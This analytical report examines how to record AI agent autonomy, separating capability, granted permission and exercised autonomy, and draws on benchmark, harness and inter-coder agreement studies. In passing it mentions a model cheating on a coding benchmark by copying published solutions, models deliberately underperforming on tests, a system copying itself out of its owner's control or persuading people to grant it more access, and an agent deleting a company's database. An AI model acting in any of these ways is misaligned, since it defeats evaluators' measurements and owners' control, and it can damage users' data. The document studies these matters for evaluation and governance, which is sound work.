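Propensities need a separate test from capabilities. An evaluator can prove that a system has a dangerous capability by eliciting it once, in any setting, although failing to elicit it doesn't prove that it is absent. To establish a propensity, the evaluator needs a representative sample of the settings in which the system will work, which is much harder. An auditor could therefore know that the shop's agent can delete a table but know very little about how often it would.

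Sharkey and colleagues count certain prompts and retrieval databases (stores of documents that the system consults) as part of the system, because they change what it can do. A model may lack skill in cyberattacks, but the system may gain that skill if its prompt includes the manual for an attack tool. A deployer can thus alter absolute capabilities as well as affordances, so this framework does not divide model from deployment either. Within the harness, prompts shape capabilities, while the program that connects the models affects affordances.

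Stix and colleagues take their definition of an AI system from this framework. They focus on what surrounds a system because they think researchers do not yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They therefore recommend first asking whether a task needs an affordance, then using permissions to limit the affordances it does need. The EU's code of practice groups its sources of risk in a similar way.

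### A third value for what the system does

Capability and permission together don't determine how much a system does alone. Anthropic's usage data show that models exercise less autonomy than they could handle, and Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". On this view, autonomy emerges from a deployment and is not a fixed property of a model or a system. It would therefore be useful for a taxonomy to record exercised autonomy, meaning what the system does alone, in addition to what it can do and what it is allowed to do.

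The table shows how the three could come apart in the shop. The last column describes possible outcomes, not necessary ones.

| Configuration | Can | May | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Work through ten thousand records unaided | Change the live database without asking | Merges most records but stops to ask about accounts it can't match |
| B | The same | Prepare a change and run it after approval | Runs nearly everything it proposes, because the reviewer has stopped reading |
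| C | The same | Read the database and propose a script | Writes a script that an employee runs unread |

In B and C, the agent's decisions could reach the database with less scrutiny than in A, where the agent at least asks about the difficult cases. Neither of the first two columns would show this.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives some evidence that an agent's actual behaviour differs from its written permissions. Participants wrote standing rules for an agent and set most of them to "ask", so the agent returned many decisions to them while it worked. They approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. An assessor who read only the rules would have recorded that the agent was closely controlled. The study attributes the problem partly to the rules, which left the important decisions for later. A better design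 might narrow the gap, but confirming this would still require data on approvals.

What an agent may do also differs from what someone asked it to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish between the two. The shop's agent needs write access to merge customers, and the same access may let it empty the orders table, which nobody requested. This distinction doesn't require a fourth autonomy value, since an ordinary task description already records the request. Without that description, an assessor can't tell whether the agent went too far or merely used the freedom it had.

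The entry for exercised autonomy should describe how often the agent stops, for what reasons, and how often the reviewer changes anything. A third scale with the safest behaviour at the bottom wouldn't be enough. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that more of a capability consistently improves performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can harm it. An agent that never asks will merge the wrong customers' records, and one that asks about every record will teach its reviewer to click "approve" without checking.

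### What the extra values cost

Eide and Holt's proposal illustrates how much work separate records can require. In their example, a robot that works near people in an institution such as a care home must complete at least 400 supervised hours, or fifty eight-hour shifts, of one task at one site before it qualifies for conditional autonomy there. It must also need no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time, and have no unresolved serious incidents.

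Even this buys limited certainty. The intervention rule allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot whose true rate is twice the limit would need two on average. If interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that it needs none or one, and so passes this part of the test, is

e^(−2) × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41

About two in five such robots would pass, and a stricter test would cost even more. Eide and Holt present their thresholds as proposals to revise when evidence arrives.

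The shop needs nothing like this, and its three values take very different amounts of work to record. It can read the granted autonomy from the product's settings and the database login's rights in a few minutes. The maker of the coding product can rate capability once for each version and standard set of tools, then share the result with ten thousand shops. Exercised autonomy takes the most work because someone has to examine logs, but a small shop could check a sample of approvals each month. Separate values can also save work. ExxonMobil can move its repair system between A2 and A3 without rating its capability again, while a combined score would need a new assessment after each change.

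### Whether the values move together

Zheng and colleagues' two examples are far too few to show whether capability predicts permission well enough to make recording both unnecessary. The examples do fit a pattern in which more capable systems get more freedom, but the paper's cap on permission would produce a correlation by itself. Suppose that the five capability levels are equally common, and that organisations choose the permission at random from the levels the cap allows. The correlation between C and A would then be about 0.61, even though nobody considered capability except to respect the cap. Even with that correlation, capability would explain less than 40% of the variation in permission.

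Even if capability and granted autonomy were much more strongly correlated, assessors would still need to record both, because the exceptions are the cases they most want to find. A single score would hide the rare weak system that has been granted broad autonomy.

Sharkey and colleagues raise a more worrying version of this objection. They treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions, but think the two may become correlated in highly capable systems. Thieves have more reason to steal such a system, which would put it in the hands of people who ignore the owner's limits. The system might also copy itself out of the owner's control, or persuade people to give it more access. In each case its affordances grow without any decision by its owner, so the record of granted autonomy becomes less accurate as capability rises. This makes granted autonomy a weaker safeguard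 for the most capable systems. It doesn't support merging the two values, because an auditor could detect the change only by comparing what the owner granted with what the system can access.

### Separate records and divided responsibility

Separate records could also let everyone avoid blame. The provider rates the capability and the shop sets the permission. After an accident, the provider can point to an accurate rating and the shop to a permission that the rating allowed. Both records may be correct even though nobody was assigned to check one against the other. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have, in some settings, shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this works badly when the people responsible lack practical control. A provider could do the same with a two-value taxonomy by publishing a capability level and treating everything else as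 the customer's responsibility.

Control over agents is already divided among the actors in the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that none of them fully understands how the whole system works. Users understand best what they will use the AI for, but they may not know about limitations that developers found earlier. A combined autonomy score would not give either group the knowledge it lacks, and would make it harder to find out later whether the model, the product or the permission had changed.

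*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes a similar case based on liability. Legal and moral responsibility both require an identifiable party whose contribution to a harm can be established. When an agent combines parts from a model developer, the maintainers of add-on skills and a platform operator, the harm may come from how the parts interact, and each contribution may be too small to make anyone culpable. The paper proposes traceable records that let investigators attribute causes across the parties. Separate entries for capability, permission and behaviour would be a modest start, provided each entry records who made it and when.

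Traceability helps after an accident, but it doesn't ensure that anyone compares the entries beforehand. The problem hardly arises at ExxonMobil because one organisation rates the capability and sets the permission, so its experience is weak evidence for a case like PocketOS, where three firms controlled different parts. Eide and Holt assign an evaluator to each record and let the system's certificate limit what a site may authorise, so the site operator must at least read the certificate.

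In the shop's case, whoever grants the permission should probably make the comparison, since that is the last decision before the agent acts. The owner would need the maker of the coding product to state what the agent can do with the tools supplied, including what it could reach with a login broader than the job needs. The maker would in turn depend on the model's developer for much of that information.

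## Whether capability can be measured apart from configuration

Deciding what an agent may do requires first testing what it can do. Every test of an agent runs a model in some harness, with some tools, a time limit and a budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), so the score measures the whole combination. If a new harness could change scores as much as a new model does, a "capability" entry in a taxonomy would provide little information about the model.

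*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on medical tasks, treats a harness as three procedures. One selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees, one carries out the model's actions and prepares the next turn, and one ends the run. An agent is then a pair, a model in a harness, and the variation in its scores has four sources:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + pairing effect + run-to-run variation

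A harness that changed every model's score by the same amount would be a minor problem, because an evaluator could estimate the effect and subtract it. The problem is greater when different harnesses suit different models, because the evaluator's choice of harness can then determine which model scores higher.

The effect of permissions is much easier to remove from a test. An evaluator can copy the shop's database, give the agent full write access to the copy and switch off approval. The result then doesn't depend on whether the shop later chooses configuration A, B or C. But an evaluator can't remove the harness, because a model without one only produces text.

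### Elicitation and fair upper bounds

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organisation's process. Staff first run a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a suitable harness (sometimes a commercial one, such as Claude Code) and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

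Let s(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h, where h now includes the tools and the budget, and let K(m) be the best score that anyone could plausibly get out of the model. Leaving aside luck and cheating,

s(m, h) ≤ K(m)

A good score on an evaluation shows that the model can perform at least that well, but a poor score shows the limit of its capability only if the evaluators tried hard enough to get its best performance.

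A score is a fair upper bound on capability if evaluators have tried the harnesses that determined users would try, and if more tokens, time or attempts no longer raise it. The tasks must also be hard enough that the model still fails some of them. The model has to be trying, since a low score from one that refuses or deliberately underperforms reflects its propensities. Even then, the bound needs a margin because developers keep improving harnesses after they release a model.

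*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example of how weak elicitation can understate capability. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software projects, when it ran in a standardised harness, and 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code. Anyone who took the first figure as a ceiling would have underestimated by 9.5 percentage points what the model could do in a product already available to customers.

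Scores can also be too high. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised the same test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* after finding that a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. Internet access had raised the model's score by letting it look up answers, which it could not do for the shop because no website lists the shop's duplicate customers.

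### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do unaided is METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and H is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

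P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half.

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

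A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent works alone, and agents that succeed typically finish several times faster than a person would. Horizons also don't add up over many small jobs, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The shop's clean-up is therefore a very short task repeated ten thousand times, and the shop mostly needs to know how often the agent gets it wrong. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, which would require testing on many more tasks, including very short ones. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. That figure is extrapolated from an assumed curve, but it shows how much shorter tasks may have to be for a model to do them as reliably as a business would want.

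Reporting a time horizon as a single number also overstates its precision. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better evidence than any one model's level,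 which is what a taxonomy records.

The harness has also changed across the series. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models ran in METR's standard harness, which METR altered slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR now chooses a harness for each model. Some of the growth in horizons may therefore come from better harnesses. Including those gains is probably right for estimating risk, since criminals can use better harnesses too, but the trend then describes whole agents and not just trained networks.

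### What the test conditions leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the results. The people whose completion times served as the human baseline had little background knowledge of the work, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Most jobs depend on other people, earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. Models did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and substantially worse in later work when METR judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

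The tests also have no reviewer, approval step or live customers. Leaving these out makes the horizon a measure of autonomous capability because it removes the limits a deployer would set, but it also removes the conditions under which the agent will work.

How much this matters is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from models' scores on a general capability index, with the horizons OpenAI and Google found for their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios compare extrapolated horizons with internal data on different tasks, so they shouldn't be used as a conversion rate. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone, and Naam attributes it to real work being far messier than benchmark tasks.

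### Changing the harness or the model

In one of the better-controlled experiments, Dan and colleagues gave three models with downloadable weights the same 642 software tasks in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 minutes per task. One harness, mini-swe-agent, provides a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and do not have the 30-second limit.

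The harness hardly mattered for two of the three models. The gap between best and worst results was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3. For Inkling, the weakest of the three, it was 7.5 points. Within a single harness, mini-swe-agent, five models ranged from 87.2% to 97.5%.

Across the nine combinations of model and harness, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded. The model explained 2.7%, about nine times as much as the harness (0.3%), and the pairing of the two added about 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on particular tasks. But most scores were above 90%, which left little room for either the model or the harness to make a difference, and much of the gap between models came from Inkling.

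A subset of 51 hard tasks leaves more room for scores to differ. On these tasks, the best and worst harnesses were 2 points apart for GLM-5.3, 8 for Kimi K3 and 22 for Inkling. The best and worst of the five models run in mini-swe-agent were 35 points apart. The researchers chose these tasks partly because several models had failed them, which probably widens the differences between models.

Another experiment points the other way. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests three models in each of four harnesses on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers. Changing only the harness shifted the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 20 points each and that of GPT-4o by 27. With the tool-calling harness, the best and worst models were only 7 points apart. Another harness, which adds worked examples to the prompt, tripled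 the gap between Sonnet and Haiku.

The table compares the effects within each test, in percentage points.

| Test | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, 642 tasks | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 | 10 (five models, mini-swe-agent) |
| Dan and colleagues, 51 hard tasks | 2, 8 and 22 | 35 (five models, mini-swe-agent) |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 15 tasks | 20, 20 and 27 | 7 (three models, tool-calling) |

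The τ-bench figures deserve much less weight because they come from 15 tasks with one attempt at each. A difference of 27 points is four tasks, and a success rate of two in three has a standard error of about 12 points. But the same harness came last for all three models, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

Larger samples have also produced big harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites differences of 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test, and swings of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on several benchmarks with common infrastructure. Published improvements from one model to the next are often only 2 to 4 points, so a buyer comparing two models tested in different harnesses could easily mistake a better harness for a better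 model.

Changing the model can have a large effect too. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites work in which changing the model in a fixed harness doubled or tripled the share of problems solved. The paper also reports that computing resources and random seeds can noticeably shift results even when the model and harness stay the same.

The model still matters when a person directs the work. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script, used for further training of a model, run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested only one task, so the exact figure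 may not apply to other work.

Differences in the kind of work tested probably explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models. Its estimate of agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. Both estimates are uncertain, and the second value could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. A harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score, so two agents with the same score may fail on different tasks.

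Stronger models may depend less on their harness, as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did compared with Inkling. Three models are too few to establish that, and ceiling effects would produce the same pattern. Even when a model scores nearly the same in two harnesses, it may use different numbers of tokens. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. If the shop's budget covered only the smaller amount, the agent might finish less work in mini-swe-agent.

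### What happens when people are in the loop

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study measured agents at work with their users present. Its main measure was turn length, the time Claude Code works before it stops. Most turns were short, and their length hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

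This rise in turn length was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended purely on capability, turn length should have jumped with each new model. It suggests that turn length rose because users came to trust the tool, gave it more ambitious work and benefited from product improvements. The smooth rise is better evidence against an immediate effect of new models than against a delayed one, since people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a sudden change.

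Users also relied more on auto-approval as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in Claude Code in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. In the shop, that would be a move from B towards A with no change of model. But the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start.

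Experienced users kept supervising, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. A record of only the approval setting would miss the second kind of supervision.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as a planning mode may have affected the count. The result means that an agent can exercise less autonomy on difficult work even if its permissions stay the same.

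Capability and exercised autonomy rose together among Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models, a better product and more practised users could each have contributed, and usage data alone cannot separate their effects.

Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise a "deployment overhang". It compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 42 minutes of the longest turns in its own data, but warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is how long a task takes a human, while Anthropic's is how long the agent runs. A faster model would have shorter turns without being any less capable. The overhang may well exist, but dividing one figure by the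 other wouldn't give its size.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Claude assigned these labels. In manual checks, its labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

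The study is also limited to one provider, and its best data come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Turn length also depends on the model's speed and on how much work the agent hands to helper agents running in parallel. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, possibly because the user base doubled by mid-February or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. This decline is a reason not to base a forecast on the earlier rise.

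Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The analysis builds on the autonomy study but instead examines whether people without formal coding training can direct an agent through complex technical work. By then, users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool, so figures from the first months of its growth may already describe a different population.

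### Scoring autonomy from code

The autonomy that a deployment grants an agent is easier to inspect directly. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code, the part of the harness that runs the model and connects it to tools and people. An inspector reads the code and scores it against a taxonomy with two main attributes, impact and oversight. The agent doesn't have to run, so the method avoids the cost of live tests and the risk of the agent doing damage during them. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications. This shows that an inspector can apply the method to real code, but not whether the scores predict accidents.

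In the shop example, an inspector using this method would find that A has a tool that writes to the live database and no step that waits for a person, so A would probably score high on impact and low on oversight. B would score the same on impact but higher on oversight. C would score lower on impact because its code provides no way to write. The inspector could assign these scores without knowing which model the agent uses, and replacing the model with a weaker one would not change them. Code inspection is therefore a useful counterpart to a capability test, which does not measure the permissions recorded in the code.

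But the code is only part of a configuration. A database login may carry more rights than the job needs, and those rights are stored in the database. Users can change approval settings while the agent is running. At PocketOS, an assessor reading the orchestration code would probably not have found the access token, which was in an unrelated file. The approval step in B looks the same in code whether or not the employee reads the proposals. An assessor would also need to check the login's rights and any stored passwords, and look at logs to see what the employee does.

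### How far the two separate in practice

An agent's autonomous capability and the autonomy its deployer grants it can be assessed independently. An evaluator can measure capability by lifting the deployer's restrictions in a safe copy of the setting and observing what the agent does. Granted autonomy can be assessed by reading the restrictions, without running the agent.

Separating capability from the harness works less well, and how badly it fails depends on the task. On well-specified coding work, a strong model's score may differ by only a couple of points between good harnesses. On web browsing, even the ranking of models may change with the harness. The shop's clean-up involves both code and judgement about customers, so a coding benchmark would be weak evidence that the harness hardly matters there.

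*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing the same models in several harnesses when evaluating the model, and treating the harness as part of the subject when evaluating the deployed system. A taxonomy could follow the same rule. An entry for a model would then give a range of scores, along with the harnesses, tools, budget and date of the tests. The developer of an open-weight model needs such a range because it can't know which harness people will use. The maker of a coding product has a fixed harness, so it can test that one combination.

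A few settings affect both quantities. Internet access can raise an agent's score and also extend what it can reach. A longer time limit lets it finish harder tasks but also lengthens the time before anyone checks on it. A reviewer who corrects mistakes raises the success rate, so a test run in configuration B would credit the agent with some of the employee's work. The evaluator can avoid this by testing without a reviewer. Tools and time limits have to appear in both entries, as test conditions under capability and as things the shop has allowed under permission.

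If the maker of the coding product releases a better harness for the same model, the shop needs a new capability rating. The agent's permissions may not have changed, but it could now finish far more of the job before it stops to ask.

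## Whether coders agree when they classify autonomy

A capability score and a list of permissions are useful in a taxonomy only if the people who fill it in, called coders, agree on where each one belongs. Researchers measure inter-coder agreement by having two or more coders classify the same items independently and comparing the results. In a risk register, two coders who disagree about a category may send the same problem to different owners.

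### How kappa corrects for luck

Suppose two coders sort the same 100 risks into "model" or "deployment", with these results:

| | Second coder: model | Second coder: deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: model | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First coder: deployment | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 risks, so the observed agreement is 0.70. But two people who never read the descriptions would also agree some of the time. Each coder chose "model" for 55 risks and "deployment" for 45. If both had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed with probability

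0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieved:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A common convention calls agreement "substantial" from 0.61 upwards, and these coders fall well short of that. For 30 of the 100 risks, the suggested owner would depend on who did the coding. With 100 items, the estimate is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.57.

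Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected proposed annotations of how faults spread through a software system. They agreed on 97.4% of decisions, yet kappa was only 0.59. Each reviewer accepted nearly 97% of the annotations, so they would have agreed about 93.6% of the time by chance. A taxonomy that puts almost every risk under deployment would have the same problem, because a few disagreements would lower kappa sharply. Kappas from studies with different categories are therefore only roughly comparable.

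### The CSET survey experiment

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ran one of the few experiments on how people classify the autonomy of AI systems. It developed four classification frameworks in discussions with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports how well people could use them.

CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 13% described themselves as highly familiar with AI. Each person read one framework and then short descriptions of several systems, such as a missile-defence system, a credit scorer and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. They chose a level for each dimension of each system, producing 1,831 system classifications.

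| Framework | What respondents classified | Levels of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High-to-none | Autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none |
| Significant-to-minimal | Autonomy and impact | Significant, some, minimal |
| Action-to-perception | Autonomy and impact | Action, decision, perception |
| OECD-type | Nine dimensions, including autonomy and impact | High, medium, low |

In the action-to-perception framework, a system has "action" autonomy if it carries out its decisions without a person, "decision" autonomy if it produces a prediction or recommendation but a person has to act on it, and "perception" autonomy if it only flags information for a person to evaluate. The shop's agent would have action autonomy in configuration A, where it changes the live database freely. In C, where it can only read the database, proposing a script would suggest decision autonomy, and writing a plain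 report might suggest perception autonomy. B is hard to classify because a person approves each change but the agent's software carries it out.

Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if that level also matched the experts' choice. The threshold allows for a margin of error around a simple majority, but it still permits plenty of disagreement. If 65% choose one of three levels and the rest split evenly between the other two, two randomly chosen respondents will agree only about 48% of the time.

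Even so, few autonomy classifications were consistent. The action-to-perception framework did best of the three that covered only autonomy and impact. Its users gave a consistent impact level to five of eight systems but a consistent autonomy level to only two. Users of the OECD-type framework gave a consistent impact level to five of seven systems and a consistent autonomy level to one.

That one system was Caster, which predicts harmful interactions between drugs. The experts had rated its autonomy as low, but 76% of respondents rated it as medium. The respondents had a reasonable case, because the framework defined medium autonomy as providing "predictions or recommendations for human action", and Caster was described as predicting interactions, with scientists then evaluating its output. The mismatch may be due to an unclear boundary between the levels rather than to the respondents'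 lack of expertise.

Aiken also calculated how often pairs of respondents agreed, without correcting for chance. Across the three frameworks with two dimensions, agreement was highest, at 94%, for the impact of the missile-defence system. It was lowest, at 28%, for the autonomy of a search-and-rescue detector and of a tool that rates the quality of face images. Both 28% figures came from the high-to-none framework, which has four levels, so people choosing at random would have agreed 25% of the time.

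When Aiken required only a simple majority instead of 65% agreement, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy level more than doubled for the significant-to-minimal and action-to-perception frameworks and tripled for the OECD-type framework. So respondents often leaned the same way without reaching 65%. This may partly explain the better result for action autonomy in the OECD's survey test, which counted simple majorities. A simple majority is enough for reporting a survey result, but a risk register usually has only one or two coders, and they may not classify a system as the majority would.

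### Rubrics, labels and missing facts

The experiment also gives some evidence that a rubric helps coders agree. In the first round, about half of the respondents received the rubric, a one-page grid that summarised each combination of autonomy and impact. Those without it matched the experts on 43% of the dimensions they classified, significantly less often than those who had it. But the two 28% results came from people who had the rubric, so it wasn't enough for the hardest cases.

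Aiken also reports that coders classified autonomy better with descriptive labels such as "action" and "decision" than with "high" and "medium", but the evidence for this is weaker. The questionnaire for CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* shows that the significant-to-minimal and action-to-perception frameworks defined their autonomy levels in identical words, so comparing these two best isolates the effect of the labels. Aiken found that consistency on autonomy differed mainly between the high-to-none framework and these two, not between the two. Changing the labels alone seems to have done little to improve consistency on autonomy.

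The high-to-none framework also differed in having longer definitions, four levels instead of three, and no worked examples. It was the only one to define autonomy as the degree to which a system "has the capability" to work without human involvement. The significant-to-minimal and action-to-perception frameworks defined it by what the system does without human involvement during normal operation.

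This difference in wording is close to the difference between autonomous capability and granted autonomy. A coder who took "has the capability" literally would give the shop's agent the same level in A, B and C. But the framework's description of medium autonomy covers systems that make recommendations for a person to carry out, so another coder could reasonably choose medium for C. The experiment can't show whether mixing the two ideas caused the lower consistency, because CSET changed the length, the number of levels and the examples at the same time.

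Missing facts caused disagreement that better definitions could not have fixed. The description of the face-image tool said that developers of facial recognition used its scores, but it didn't give a specific use. Respondents placed the tool in industries ranging from communications to public administration, and 64% thought it posed a risk to fundamental rights. Similarly, a register entry that reads "agent merges duplicate customer records" doesn't mention whether anyone approves the merges. One coder may imagine configuration A and another configuration B, so they could choose different levels even if both applied the definitions perfectly.

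Usually three to five experts classified each system, though some systems had fewer, and CSET combined their answers into a consensus. Aiken reports some disagreement among the experts too, and for this reason treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency. CSET also surveyed 11 US government officials, who were consistent on 57% of impact classifications and 29% of autonomy classifications. The sample is very small, with only four to six officials classifying each system, but it suggests that the gap between impact and autonomy isn't limited to amateurs.

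The survey took just under 11 minutes on average, and none of the systems was an agent built on a large language model. A trained risk manager with a full description of the shop's setup should do better than these respondents. The experiment is better evidence that short descriptions and brief instructions are inadequate than that autonomy is impossible to classify.

### Near-perfect agreement on two bands

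A much newer study reports almost complete agreement on autonomy. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They classified each incident as low or high autonomy and assigned it one or more of 12 failure modes, such as "limited visibility" and "no timely intervention". Two authors independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total, then divided the other 556 between them. Kappa was 0.95 for autonomy. For the failure modes, it ranged from 0.74, for behaviour that drifts over time, to 0.93, for users not knowing that they were dealing with an AI or what role it had.

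If the 139 incidents divided between the bands in the same proportions as the whole collection, a kappa of 0.95 means the coders disagreed on only about three of them. The coding tasks in 2020 and 2026 differed in several ways, so this result does not show that coding autonomy became easy between those years.

The coders had only two bands to choose from. Autonomy is low if the user directs or takes part in the work and is involved in each contribution the agent makes. It is high if the agent takes the lead and the user only delegates the task, approves what the agent proposes or observes what it has done. On a five-level scale, coders can easily disagree about whether a system belongs at level 4 or level 5, but here both levels would fall into the high band.

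The coders also knew the scheme extremely well because they had developed the failure modes themselves from a random subset of 200 incidents, revising and recoding through more than sixteen rounds before they measured agreement. CSET's respondents had read their framework only once. Wang and colleagues' result is thus closer to an upper limit for careful coders than to what the shop should expect from an employee with a printed taxonomy.

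The question was also more concrete. The coders recorded the role that people actually held at the moment of failure, and did not have to estimate what the agent could have done in other circumstances. News reports often make clear whether a person was taking part in a conversation or had left an agent to work alone, but they rarely contain the results of a capability test.

The mix of incidents probably also helped coders agree. Of the 695 incidents, 453 were in the low band, and many of those involved a chatbot talking to one person. Coders need little judgement to tell a chatbot that posed as a therapist from the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Agreement might be lower if every incident involved a coding agent and the approval settings varied.

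The shop's configuration B is hard to classify under the two bands. A person approves each change, which sounds like the involvement in each contribution that defines low autonomy, but the definition of the high band explicitly includes approving what the agent proposes. Coders could decide by asking who leads the work. In B the agent does, so A and B would both be high. Coders might agree on this every time, but their entry would no longer show that the shop had added an approval step.

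Wang and colleagues acknowledge this loss of detail. They code autonomy as high whether a user approves a plan before the agent carries it out or sees only a summary afterwards. They used two bands because incident reports rarely document approval requirements, background execution or the scope of an agent's actions consistently enough for finer coding. Their coders' agreement was high partly because they did not have to make distinctions that the reports could not support.

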